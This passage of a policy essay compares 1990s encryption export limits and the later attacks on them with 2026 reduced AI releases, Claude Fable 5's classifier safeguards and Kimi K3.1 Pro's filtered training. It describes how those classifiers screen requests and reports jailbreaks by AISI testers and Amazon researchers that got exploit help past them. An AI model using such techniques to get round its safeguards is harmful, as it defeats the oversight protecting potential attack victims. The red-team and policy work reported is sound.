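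The State Department applied the same reasoning when it allowed the export of Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, which has working source code printed in it, but not of a disk containing the same code. Cryptographers found the decision ridiculous, and critics asked whether officials thought terrorists couldn't type. The committee answered on the government's behalf that typing in the code took an extra step, that people would make mistakes doing it, and that the controls worked by combining many such obstacles.

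The committee agreed with the defenders that the controls had done a good deal to slow the use of encryption around the world. It reasoned that the controls clearly limited foreign sales of American encryption, that American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and that very few foreign companies offered the kind of encryption most people would use, built into ordinary software such as a word processor or an email program. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, published in January 1996, had found no general-purpose software with encryption from any manufacturer outside the United States. Most of the hundreds of foreign products in the surveys were separate security programs, which people had to seek out, install and learn to use.

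There is good evidence for how the delay would have come about. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption. Americans could replace it with something stronger, but the committee expected that many would not bother. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for checking users' identities over a network, stripped out all its encryption code to avoid trouble with the rules. One company removed every cryptographic feature from a product, including some it could have exported freely. Another avoided building its software from separable parts because it feared that officials would refuse a licence if a customer could swap the weak encryption for stronger encryption.

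Nobody could show how much more encryption foreigners would have used without the controls. Supporters of the controls pointed out that few businesses abroad used encryption and that much of the traffic the United States intercepted was unencrypted. But few Americans used encryption either, though no law stopped them, which suggests that ignorance and inconvenience explained much of the low use. The comparison is imperfect because American companies often sold the same weakened product at home to avoid maintaining two versions. The FBI told the committee that the controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption inside the United States as well. A country with similar software that American export rules didn't affect would have been a better comparison, but none existed in the 1990s.

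The answer also depends on what would have been exported instead of the 40-bit versions. If the alternative was free export, the 40-bit limit held back strong encryption. But the limit was itself a concession, and without the 1992 agreement many of these products might have gone abroad with no encryption at all. In that case the export versions gave foreigners a little more protection than they would have had and accustomed them to expecting it. Customers whose browsers encrypted credit card numbers could then ask why the encryption was so weak.

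Diffie and Landau opposed the controls, and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in ending them. They nevertheless concluded that the policy had held back encryption both abroad and at home, and that it had succeeded for forty of its fifty years. That conclusion is more credible from critics than from officials. But they thought the policy failed in the 1990s, the decade of the 40-bit export version. It had succeeded earlier, when governments and banks were almost the only customers for encryption and the United States could control physical equipment.

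They attribute the failure mainly to the internet, which created a demand for encryption and made software much harder to keep within borders. Open-source software added to the difficulty because anyone can change its published code, so programmers abroad could easily add encryption to an open-source operating system that left the United States without it. The military also wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and the export rules discouraged companies from making that software secure enough for military use.

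In 2001, after the government had relaxed the controls, the U.S. Department of Commerce still wrote that they "can be very effective", because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography and most of the countries with advanced encryption industries shared American security concerns. This is a reason to expect controls to work, but it isn't evidence that they did.

Measuring the effect of the export limits would require knowing how many messages the United States read because their senders used weak encryption or none, and how many of those senders would otherwise have used something stronger. Intelligence agencies might know the first number, but they have not published it. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members held security clearances, but the committee reported only that supporters described the unencrypted share of intercepted traffic as significant. Even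 someone with access to every secret file could only guess the second number.

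## What damage did the weakened versions do later?

The harm from the export versions is easier to measure than the benefits, because weakened encryption stayed in use long after the rules changed and researchers could test it. They found it in web servers, mobile phones and police radios. Their results show how many systems an attacker could have broken into, but provide almost no evidence of how many attackers did so, because secretly reading other people's messages leaves little trace.

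### How a weak mode outlives the rule

When a browser connects to a website, it sends a list of the ciphers it supports, and the server picks one. In the 1990s, American companies that wanted foreign customers had to accept the weakened ciphers in those customers' browsers, so their servers supported both weak and strong ciphers.

After the United States relaxed its export rules in January 2000, fewer and fewer visitors needed the weak ciphers. But keeping them caused no visible trouble, and removing them could cut off customers with old software. An up-to-date browser and server would normally choose a strong cipher anyway, so administrators had little reason to think about the weak ones.

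The browser and the server negotiate before they have a secure connection, so an attacker on the network between them can sometimes tamper with the negotiation and make them use a weak mode even though both support a strong one. Cryptographers call this a downgrade attack. Later versions of the protocol check whether anyone altered the negotiation, but the check relies on the keys the two sides have just agreed on, so an attacker who can break a weak key quickly enough can forge the check.

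The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, in 2016 that browsers in the early 2000s still accepted SSL version 2 as a fallback, which let attackers downgrade connections that should have used a newer version. Browser makers eventually removed SSL version 2, but many servers kept it.

### FREAK, Logjam and DROWN

To comply with the export rules, the designers of SSL and its successor, TLS, had weakened three parts of the system. They limited the cipher that scrambles the data to a 40-bit key. They also limited RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two methods by which a browser and a server agree on that key, to 512-bit numbers. The 40-bit and 512-bit lengths are not comparable, because an attacker on RSA or Diffie-Hellman solves a mathematical problem instead of trying every key. Researchers had first solved that problem for a 512-bit RSA key in 1999.

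Between March 2015 and March 2016, researchers announced a practical attack on each of the three weakened parts. The last three columns show the share of servers or sites vulnerable to each attack when it became public. HTTPS is an encrypted web connection, and a trusted certificate is one that browsers accept as proof of a site's identity.

| Attack | Weakened part | Time since the rules of January 2000 | All HTTPS servers | Those with trusted certificates | Million most popular sites |
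|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | 512-bit RSA | 15 years | 26.3% | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam, May 2015 | 512-bit Diffie-Hellman | 15 years | no figure | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| DROWN, March 2016 | 40-bit cipher | 16 years | 33% | 22% | 25% |

Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues discovered FREAK at the French research institute INRIA. Several widely used browsers, including Safari and Internet Explorer, had a bug that let an attacker make them accept a 512-bit RSA key when they had asked for a stronger one. The attacker still had to break that key. The PKI Consortium (2015), an industry group, estimated this would take about two weeks on a decent PC, or a few hours and about $100 of rented computing.

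Breaking one key could expose many visitors. Generating RSA keys is slow, so most servers made one weak key at startup and reused it until the next restart, and administrators rarely restart web servers. According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), researchers spent about $100 to break the weak key on the National Security Agency's own website. This let them insert content into the site but gave them no access to the agency's network.

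Ivan Ristić, a security specialist quoted by the PKI Consortium, doubted that FREAK was a very big problem in practice because so many things had to coincide. The server had to offer the weak mode and reuse its key, the browser had to have the bug, and the attacker had to be able to intercept the connection. That is a fair assessment of the risk to one person in a café, but it is less reassuring when the attacker is a government that can intercept traffic on a large scale and wait for the right combination.

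Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) at the University of Michigan scanned the internet daily for servers that still accepted the weak mode. Among servers with trusted certificates, the share that did so fell from 36.7 to 6.5 per cent in about a week. Among the million most popular sites, it fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 per cent. On 10 March, their list of vulnerable sites still included those of the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the University of Michigan.

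Logjam exploited a flaw in TLS itself rather than a browser bug, so it affected every major browser. Much of the work of breaking a Diffie-Hellman connection depends only on a large prime number, which many servers share. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the paper that introduced the attack, reports that after a week of computation on a single 512-bit prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. Since 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used that prime, the week's computation exposed connections to 7 per cent of the million most popular sites.

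The DROWN attack could expose people whose browsers had no weak mode. An attacker recorded their strong TLS connections, then exploited a server that still accepted SSL version 2 and used the same RSA key. In *DROWN*, Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) decrypted one such connection in under eight hours, using $440 of rented computing. They exploited the arrangement Doligez had attacked in 1995, in which the browser encrypted only 40 bits of the key. SSL version 2 had other serious flaws, but the 40-bit limit made DROWN cheap to carry out.

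Only 17 per cent of HTTPS servers accepted SSL version 2 themselves, but almost twice as many were exposed because many organizations used the same RSA key on another machine, such as a mail server, that still accepted the old protocol. Mail administrators had a sensible reason to keep it, because two mail servers with no cipher in common send the message unencrypted. Many administrators therefore enabled every cipher they could, on the theory that bad encryption was better than none. Aviram and colleagues knew of no attacks that had used their method before they announced it. By 2019, the share of exposed HTTPS servers had fallen to about 1.2 per cent.

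### A5/2 and GEA-1 in mobile phones

Mobile phone encryption had an export version too. GSM, the second-generation (2G) system that began in Europe, originally encrypted calls with a cipher called A5/1. Export restrictions applied to A5/1, so as GSM spread to other continents, its designers produced a weaker cipher, A5/2, for operators there.

The designers kept both ciphers secret, but researchers reverse-engineered them in 1999. A5/2 has a 64-bit key, but the best attack takes only 2^16 (65,536) steps, according to Leurent's *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2022). That is far fewer than the 2^40 steps needed to try every key in the 40-bit encryption that American companies could export. The industry deprecated A5/2 in 2007, eight years after its design became public. Leurent calls it the "export version", and other cryptographers who studied GSM give the same explanation, so the export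 motive is well attested, but only second-hand.

GEA-1 protected data instead of calls. Phones used it on GPRS, the 2G mobile internet service common in the early 2000s. Few websites encrypted their traffic then, as Green has pointed out, so the phone network's cipher was often a user's only protection.

GEA-1 also has a 64-bit key. In 2021, *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* presented the first public attack on it, with a work factor of 2^40. The cipher fills three internal registers from the key before it starts encrypting. Two of those registers together should have had 2^64 possible starting states, but the way GEA-1 filled them allowed only 2^40. An attacker with 44.5 GiB of memory and a short stretch of known text could use this to recover the key.

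The researchers at first only inferred from the mathematics that GEA-1 had been weakened for export. They generated random ciphers of the same general design and, in a million attempts, never came close to one as weak. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) had designed the cipher more than 20 years earlier. ETSI then confirmed their suspicion, telling the news site Motherboard that it had followed export rules that limited GEA-1's strength, according to XDA Developers' *Report insinuates that early mobile data networks were deliberately backdoored*.

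### TEA1 in police and industrial radio

ETSI also set the standard for TETRA, a radio system that police forces, emergency services, armies and industrial companies use around the world. TETRA originally had four secret ciphers, each with an 80-bit key, and export rules influenced who could have which. European police and emergency services could use TEA2. *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked* explains that similar services elsewhere could use TEA3 if the European Union considered their country friendly, while those in other countries, such as Iran, could get only TEA1. Commercial customers, including operators of pipelines, railways and electricity grids, usually used TEA1 too. The fourth cipher, TEA4, was hardly used.

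To see how the ciphers worked, three researchers at the Dutch security company Midnight Blue bought a TETRA radio on eBay, as Schneier notes in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, and extracted the ciphers from its software. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, found that TEA1 first compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits. It feeds the key's ten bytes one at a time into a four-byte register, mixing each new byte with the register's contents and discarding the overflow.

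TEA1 discards 48 bits of its key, while IBM's CDMF, which works the same way, discards 16. TEA1's remaining 32 bits allow about 4.3 billion keys. A consumer graphics card tried them all in 52 seconds, and Meijer and colleagues could then read both new traffic on the channel and traffic they had recorded earlier.

The export motive is better documented for TEA1 than for either of the phone ciphers. Cees Jansen, who helped develop TEA1 at Philips in 1996 and 1997, told the Crypto Museum in *TEA1* that the cipher needed the reduction to get export approval. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI body responsible for TETRA, told the journalist Kim Zetter in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that TEA1 "wouldn't be exportable" with 80 bits of real strength. He also said that government authorities had given some help with the design. Midnight Blue calls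 the reduction a backdoor and ETSI rejects the word, but both agree that it was deliberate.

Murgatroyd thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, but that is hard to believe. In January 1997, while Philips was working on TEA1, Goldberg's borrowed computers tested keys for a different cipher at a speed that would have covered every 32-bit key in under three minutes. According to the Crypto Museum, the researchers also broke TEA1 on a laptop from 1998 after ETSI played down the discovery.

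The secrecy did more harm than the short key alone would have. IBM and the makers of Lotus Notes had disclosed how they weakened their keys, so their customers could decide whether to add protection. Radio manufacturers knew about the reduction in TEA1, but they had signed confidentiality agreements, and the product descriptions listed an 80-bit key. An ETSI spokeswoman told Zetter that manufacturers could have advised customers on extra precautions, but customers probably would not have known to ask.

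Secrecy also failed to stop others from finding the weakness. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had already received TEA1 from an anonymous source and noticed the same flaw, but did not plan to publish it. Meijer and colleagues thought that hostile governments probably had the specification too. Murgatroyd knew of no attacks on TETRA, though he accepted that an intelligence agency would not announce one.

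### Was poor maintenance to blame?

One could blame the people who ran the web servers instead of the export rules. The United States relaxed the limits in 2000, and the next version of TLS required implementers to stop using the export ciphers. Administrators then had years to switch them off. Many did so within a week once they had a reason to, after FREAK, so the work can't have been very hard. Obsolete cryptography unrelated to export rules also survived. Aviram and colleagues mention SHA-1, which websites still used in their certificates, and SSL version 3.

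For the web, this objection is about half right. Better maintenance would have left few systems vulnerable to the three attacks, but without the export rules there would have been no 40-bit or 512-bit modes to leave switched on. The export ciphers were already weak when companies installed them, whereas most ciphers become obsolete gradually, as computers get faster and mathematicians find better attacks, which gives users some time to replace them.

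Even administrators who disabled export ciphers were not always safe. Many servers relied on OpenSSL, a free encryption library, and a bug in it meant that a server could still accept those ciphers. A second bug let an attacker carry out DROWN in under a minute on a single processor. It lasted from 1998 to early 2015, in code that handled the split between the secret and public parts of an export key. Programmers are less likely to notice mistakes in a mode that hardly anyone uses.

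In GEA-1 and TEA1, the weakness was part of the cipher and the designers had kept it secret, so poor maintenance explains very little. A railway that installed every update and followed every instruction for its TEA1 radios would still have had a 32-bit key.

### Who ended up with the weak versions

American officials meant the 40-bit limit to affect foreigners, but in 2015 the websites of the Senate and the NSA still supported the weak modes it left behind. ETSI also weakened TEA1 so that companies could sell radios outside Europe, but European power companies generally got it too, because ETSI reserved the stronger TEA2 for public safety and military users. Companies in the United States, an ally of most of the countries that TEA2 protected, used TEA1 to control pipelines, railways and electricity grids.

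Nobody could recall the weak versions once they were in use. Browser makers could send out an update, and most did within days of the FREAK announcement. TETRA networks are harder to fix because radios that use different ciphers can't communicate with each other. The owner has to update or replace every device, and old and new radios can't work together securely during the changeover. Meijer and colleagues expected many owners to find this infeasible. ETSI has since added three new ciphers to the standard. It also published the old ones after the researchers had extracted them, according to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*. Neither step changes the radios already in use. Even replacing every radio can't protect old messages, because anyone who recorded TEA1 traffic can now decrypt it.

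## How are AI models released in reduced form today?

Two releases from 2026 show the main ways to reduce an AI model. Anthropic keeps Claude Fable 5 on its own servers and passes risky requests to a weaker model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and then let anyone download the model. Both companies announced the limits and published figures on them, whereas buyers of TEA1 radios saw only an 80-bit key in the product description.

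### One model in two products

In April 2026 Anthropic finished a model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026), the company gave a preview to about 150 organizations through Project Glasswing, a programme for companies that defend important software. On 9 June it launched the successor in two forms, Fable 5 for general sale and Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. The two have the same weights and launched at the same price.

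The two versions differ in the systems around the model. Fable 5 has safety classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and stop the main model from answering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, a document of test results, explains how the cybersecurity classifier works. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. It passes anything suspicious to a language model trained only for this job, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated testers, with extra weight on long tasks in which the model takes many steps by itself.

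On the website and in the apps, when a classifier fires, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Developers using the programming interface get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

The cybersecurity classifier covers dual-use work, which includes requests that both defenders and attackers might make. The biology and chemistry classifier was even broader at launch. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 handed off most requests in either science. Anthropic said this was because it had become more worried about well-funded groups and because the model had become better at real laboratory problems. In one exercise, two-person teams using Mythos 5 spent 16 hours on plans to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Expert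 graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

A third classifier screens for distillation, the large-scale collection of one model's answers to train another. A distilled copy could have much of Fable 5's ability without its classifiers. The fourth covers frontier AI development, such as designing training systems and specialized chips. Anthropic says it does not want to speed up developers who lack similar safeguards. That may well be true, but those developers are also its competitors, so this limit protects the company's business, unlike the one on biology.

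Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and that in the rest Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5. That average covers all customers, most of whom never ask about exploits or viruses, so it is a poor guide to how often a virologist or a security engineer would trigger the classifiers.

Anthropic can lift some of the limits for users it has vetted. Glasswing members got the model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned a separate trusted access programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. So there are several versions, and the one a customer gets depends on what Anthropic has approved them to do.

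IBM's switch between CDMF and full DES worked in a similar way, but IBM's customers had the strong cipher on their own premises, while Fable 5's customers have neither the model nor the switch. To get the full model without permission, someone would have to defeat the classifiers or steal the weights. Anthropic conceded that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the unrestricted biological abilities, for instance by theft.

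### How much hacking ability Fable 5 loses

A classifier that refused every question about security would be easy to describe. Fable 5's limit is harder to pin down, because Opus 4.8 can do a fair amount of security work too. Anthropic's classifiers fired so consistently during its cybersecurity tests that it did not publish separate scores for Fable 5, and it treats them as nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. The difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is therefore a reasonable measure of what the public version lacks:

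| Test | What the model had to do | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description of it | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find a flaw without hints and crash the program | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Do the same and gain some control over the program's memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| ExploitBench | Reach the 16 stages of an attack on the engine that runs web code in Chrome | 78% | 40% |
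| Firefox 147 | Turn a known crash into a complete working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Mythos 5 is only slightly better than Opus 4.8 at reproducing a known flaw, but much better at turning one into an attack. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 22. The reduction therefore cuts success at writing exploits by about nine tenths and at reproducing flaws by less than a tenth. That is a fairly good pattern if the aim is to hinder attackers more than defenders, although Anthropic got it by falling back on an existing model that happened to fit, not by choosing how far to reduce each skill.

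The Firefox test left out the browser's outer defences, so an exploit that worked in the test would not by itself have compromised a real user. An ordinary customer may also get less capability than the scores in the Opus 4.8 column indicate, because that model has its own safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested the full version, Mythos 5, against whole simulated networks. It completed an attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, but failed to complete a harder version with basic defences and another that simulated an industrial control system. AISI judged that it could attack small, poorly protected company networks once it had a way in. The simulations had no human defenders, which makes them easier than attacks on real networks.

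Fable 5 scores lower only while the classifiers are working. On ExploitBench they flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns, where a turn is one round of work by the model. A single step of an attack can look like ordinary debugging, which is probably why the classifiers often needed many steps to flag a run.

### Getting past the classifiers

Nobody in those tests tried to hide anything, but a real attacker would look for a jailbreak, a way of presenting requests that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all tasks of a given kind, because an attacker who has one does not have to start again for each new target.

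Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak through a bounty programme run with the security firm Gray Swan. The programme had a private contest on Fable 5 and a public contest on Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. The public contest alone had drawn about 100,000 attempts by 5 June. Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them.

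AISI's testers got further. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably get it to finish a long one. They were still improving the attack when Fable 5 went on sale.

These results are consistent, since Anthropic could prepare for 30 published techniques, while AISI's specialists were inventing a new one. Their progress also roughly matches what Anthropic had led people to expect. The company thought the classifiers should survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts" and that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. Its stated goal was to make jailbreaks take enough time and effort that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them widely. For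 the same reason, it requires business customers to let it keep their traffic for 30 days.

This is a different kind of protection from a work factor. Doligez could search for a 40-bit key on his own institute's computers, where Netscape couldn't detect the search. Someone attacking Fable 5 has to send every attempt to Anthropic. How long an attack takes therefore matters less than whether Anthropic notices it in that time, which none of the published figures measure.

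### From version 5 to version 5.2

Anthropic has both tightened and loosened the limits on Fable since June. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the US export order had taken it off the market, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the jailbreak behind that order "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, but still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

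An 85 per cent cut within two months suggests that the launch setting was a cautious guess. Anthropic had said as much, explaining that it accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner. A company that hosts its model can correct such a guess after release, whereas the TETRA designers had to keep the key length they chose in the 1990s.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, released on 1 September, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, again each describe one model in two forms. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) finds no difference between the two except Mythos's looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Scores outside those fields support this, such as 74.6 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific research by AI agents.

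Only one of the weaker models behind Fable has been upgraded. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications now send flagged biology requests to Opus 5, a newer model, but still send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The full version, Mythos, has kept improving at hacking, and its score on a test of rediscovering known software flaws rose from 78.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 to 89.6 per cent for Mythos 5.2. Because the public's cybersecurity fallback has stayed at its June level, the gap between the capabilities available to vetted and unvetted customers has probably grown without any tightening of the rule.

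The restrictions have also spread beyond Fable. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, scored 81.3 per cent on the same test without its safeguards, higher than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's everyday model therefore had a level of skill that the company had reserved for vetted customers two months earlier, in September. Security teams can now apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to use the advanced hacking abilities of Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5, as well as those of Mythos. Anthropic has a similar programme for life scientists.

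OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its most capable cybersecurity models only to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic's product page lists scores on a test of simulated attacks of 61 per cent for one such model, GPT-6 Cyber, and 76.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2. The two companies used different tasks under the same test name, so the scores do not show which model is better at carrying out attacks.

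### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't rely on classifiers to limit what the model does, because people who run it on their own computers can leave the classifiers out. Any limit that is meant to last has to be in the weights.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. By early December it led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The model is very large, with around three trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, released in July.

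During training, Moonshot noticed that its model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of the company's response. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and an automatic score rewards success. It removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary programming exercises.

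It then compared the released model with a build trained without these cuts, which few developers have done in public. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the core of the Linux operating system, with the usual defences switched on. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives Moonshot's scores for the older K3 and for a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company:

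| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

### Weaker than what?

Filtering reduced K3.1 Pro's capability, but the model still solves well over twice as many tasks as K3. The new training added 47.7 points to K3's score, and would have added 57.2 without the filtering. The filtering held back 9.5 points, or about a sixth of the improvement.

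The effect looks larger when measured by failures, because the cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 per cent of tasks in the unfiltered build to 19 per cent in the released model. That would matter to an attacker who needed to get into one particular system, but less to one who will take any target that works and now has a free tool that succeeds about four times out of five on this test.

A product can be both reduced and improved. The 56-bit software that American companies could sell abroad from late 1996 was much weaker than the 128-bit domestic kind, but far stronger than the earlier 40-bit versions. A product is called reduced by comparison with a fuller one that most people can't have, but its marginal risk depends on what they already had.

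Fable 5 and K3.1 Pro differ greatly by that second measure. Customers could already use Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 went on sale, so if the classifiers work, the launch gave the public almost no new hacking ability. K3.1 Pro gave Moonshot's users much more. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that British government testers found K3's hacking skills far behind those of the leading models. Three months later, Moonshot had closed much of that gap, even with the filter in place.

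Moonshot has not published an explanation for why the filter took away so little, but two things probably contributed. K3.1 Pro started from K3, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Writing an exploit also draws heavily on general programming skill, so a model can work out how to do it without having read about it. Moonshot wanted to preserve that general skill and did. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent, just behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4.

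Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It said K3.1 Pro remained behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open weights let more organizations check their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review.

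The weak point in this standard is the word "public". Anyone could use Fable 5 by October, but only customers Anthropic had vetted could use its full hacking ability. An open-weight model can therefore be less capable than Mythos 5 and still give an anonymous user more hacking ability than Anthropic does. DeepSeek's model gives Moonshot a better defence. It was already available to download and, by Moonshot's own figures, scored 4.7 points higher than the released K3.1 Pro. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than DeepSeek's model, so even this small cut may have kept Moonshot from setting a new high for freely available hacking ability, at least on this test.

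If 81 per cent turns out to be too high, Moonshot can only filter the next model more strictly. Other people can retrain this one, and how well the filtering would work after retraining is a separate question.

### Are there editions for particular countries?

No AI developer is known to sell a version of its model with abilities reduced for particular countries. Anthropic announced Fable 5 as "available everywhere", and its verification programmes select customers by their work. OpenAI's system also depends on vetting. Moonshot published one set of weights for the whole world. Anthropic does sell one location-based option, which guarantees, for a 10 per cent surcharge, that the computing happens in the United States, but the model's abilities are the same.

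None of these models is strictly an export version. An American with no special approval gets the same Fable 5 as a customer in Brazil. Trusted access most resembles the exceptions in the 1990s rules, which let a foreign bank get stronger encryption than its neighbours because officials approved of the use. Anthropic has made that kind of approval the normal way to get the full version, both in the United States and abroad.

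A company that hosts its model could easily weaken it for some countries by setting its classifiers more strictly there, and outsiders would find out only by comparing answers from different places. A week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict exports of tools that look for software flaws. If adopted, such rules might lead a Chinese developer to want a weaker model for foreigners, much as American software companies did in 1992. Moonshot itself cited misuse, not export law, as the reason for its cuts.

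### CDMF, Fable 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro side by side

IBM could say that breaking CDMF would take at most 2^40 trials, whatever the message and whoever the attacker. Neither AI company can give a comparable limit for its model. The closest figure for Fable 5 is the time AISI's testers needed, but AISI warned against using it to compare the safeguards with those of other models, because its staff spent part of that time adapting their methods to a new kind of task. Moonshot's 81 per cent is more exact, but it measures how often the model succeeded on one set of flaws with one set of instructions, and a more skilled user might get better results.

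| | CDMF | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is limited | The effective key length for secret data, down from 56 bits to 40 | Answers about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and frontier AI development, which come from a weaker model | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Is the full ability still inside? | Yes in the machine, which has full DES for other jobs; no in a message already encrypted with a 40-bit key | Yes, the weights are the same as Mythos 5's | Much of it: the model solves 81% of the exploit tasks without having trained on the removed material |
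| Who holds the full version? | Customers in the United States and some approved ones abroad, such as banks | Anthropic, and vetted customers under the name Mythos 5 | Moonshot, which trained an unfiltered build for comparison |
| Can the limit be stated as a number? | Yes, at most 2^40 trials | No, only as test scores and the hours testers spent on jailbreaks | Only for one test: 81% against 90.5% |
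| Can it be changed after release? | Yes for future messages, by reconfiguring the machine; no for old ones | Yes, by Anthropic, for all customers at once | Not by Moonshot, though anyone with a copy can retrain it |

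## Can a stronger AI model be confined to one country's users?

AI developers apparently don't sell foreigners weaker models than they sell at home. But for 18 days in June 2026, the US government tried to keep two of Anthropic's models from foreigners altogether. Within hours, the order cut off American users as well as foreign ones, because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart.

### Eighteen days in June

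Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. It had tested Fable 5 with the government first, and according to Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said that officials had approved the release. That Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to one. The order applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying it.

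The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had used prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's version, as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and exposed nothing special about Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that eight other models could write the same exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's own Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's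 Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had an incentive to play down the problem. Its first statement, on the day of the order, mentioned the discovery of minor flaws but not the exploit code. However, Anthropic named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could check its claim, whereas officials had given Anthropic their evidence only verbally. If the comparisons are right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese company.

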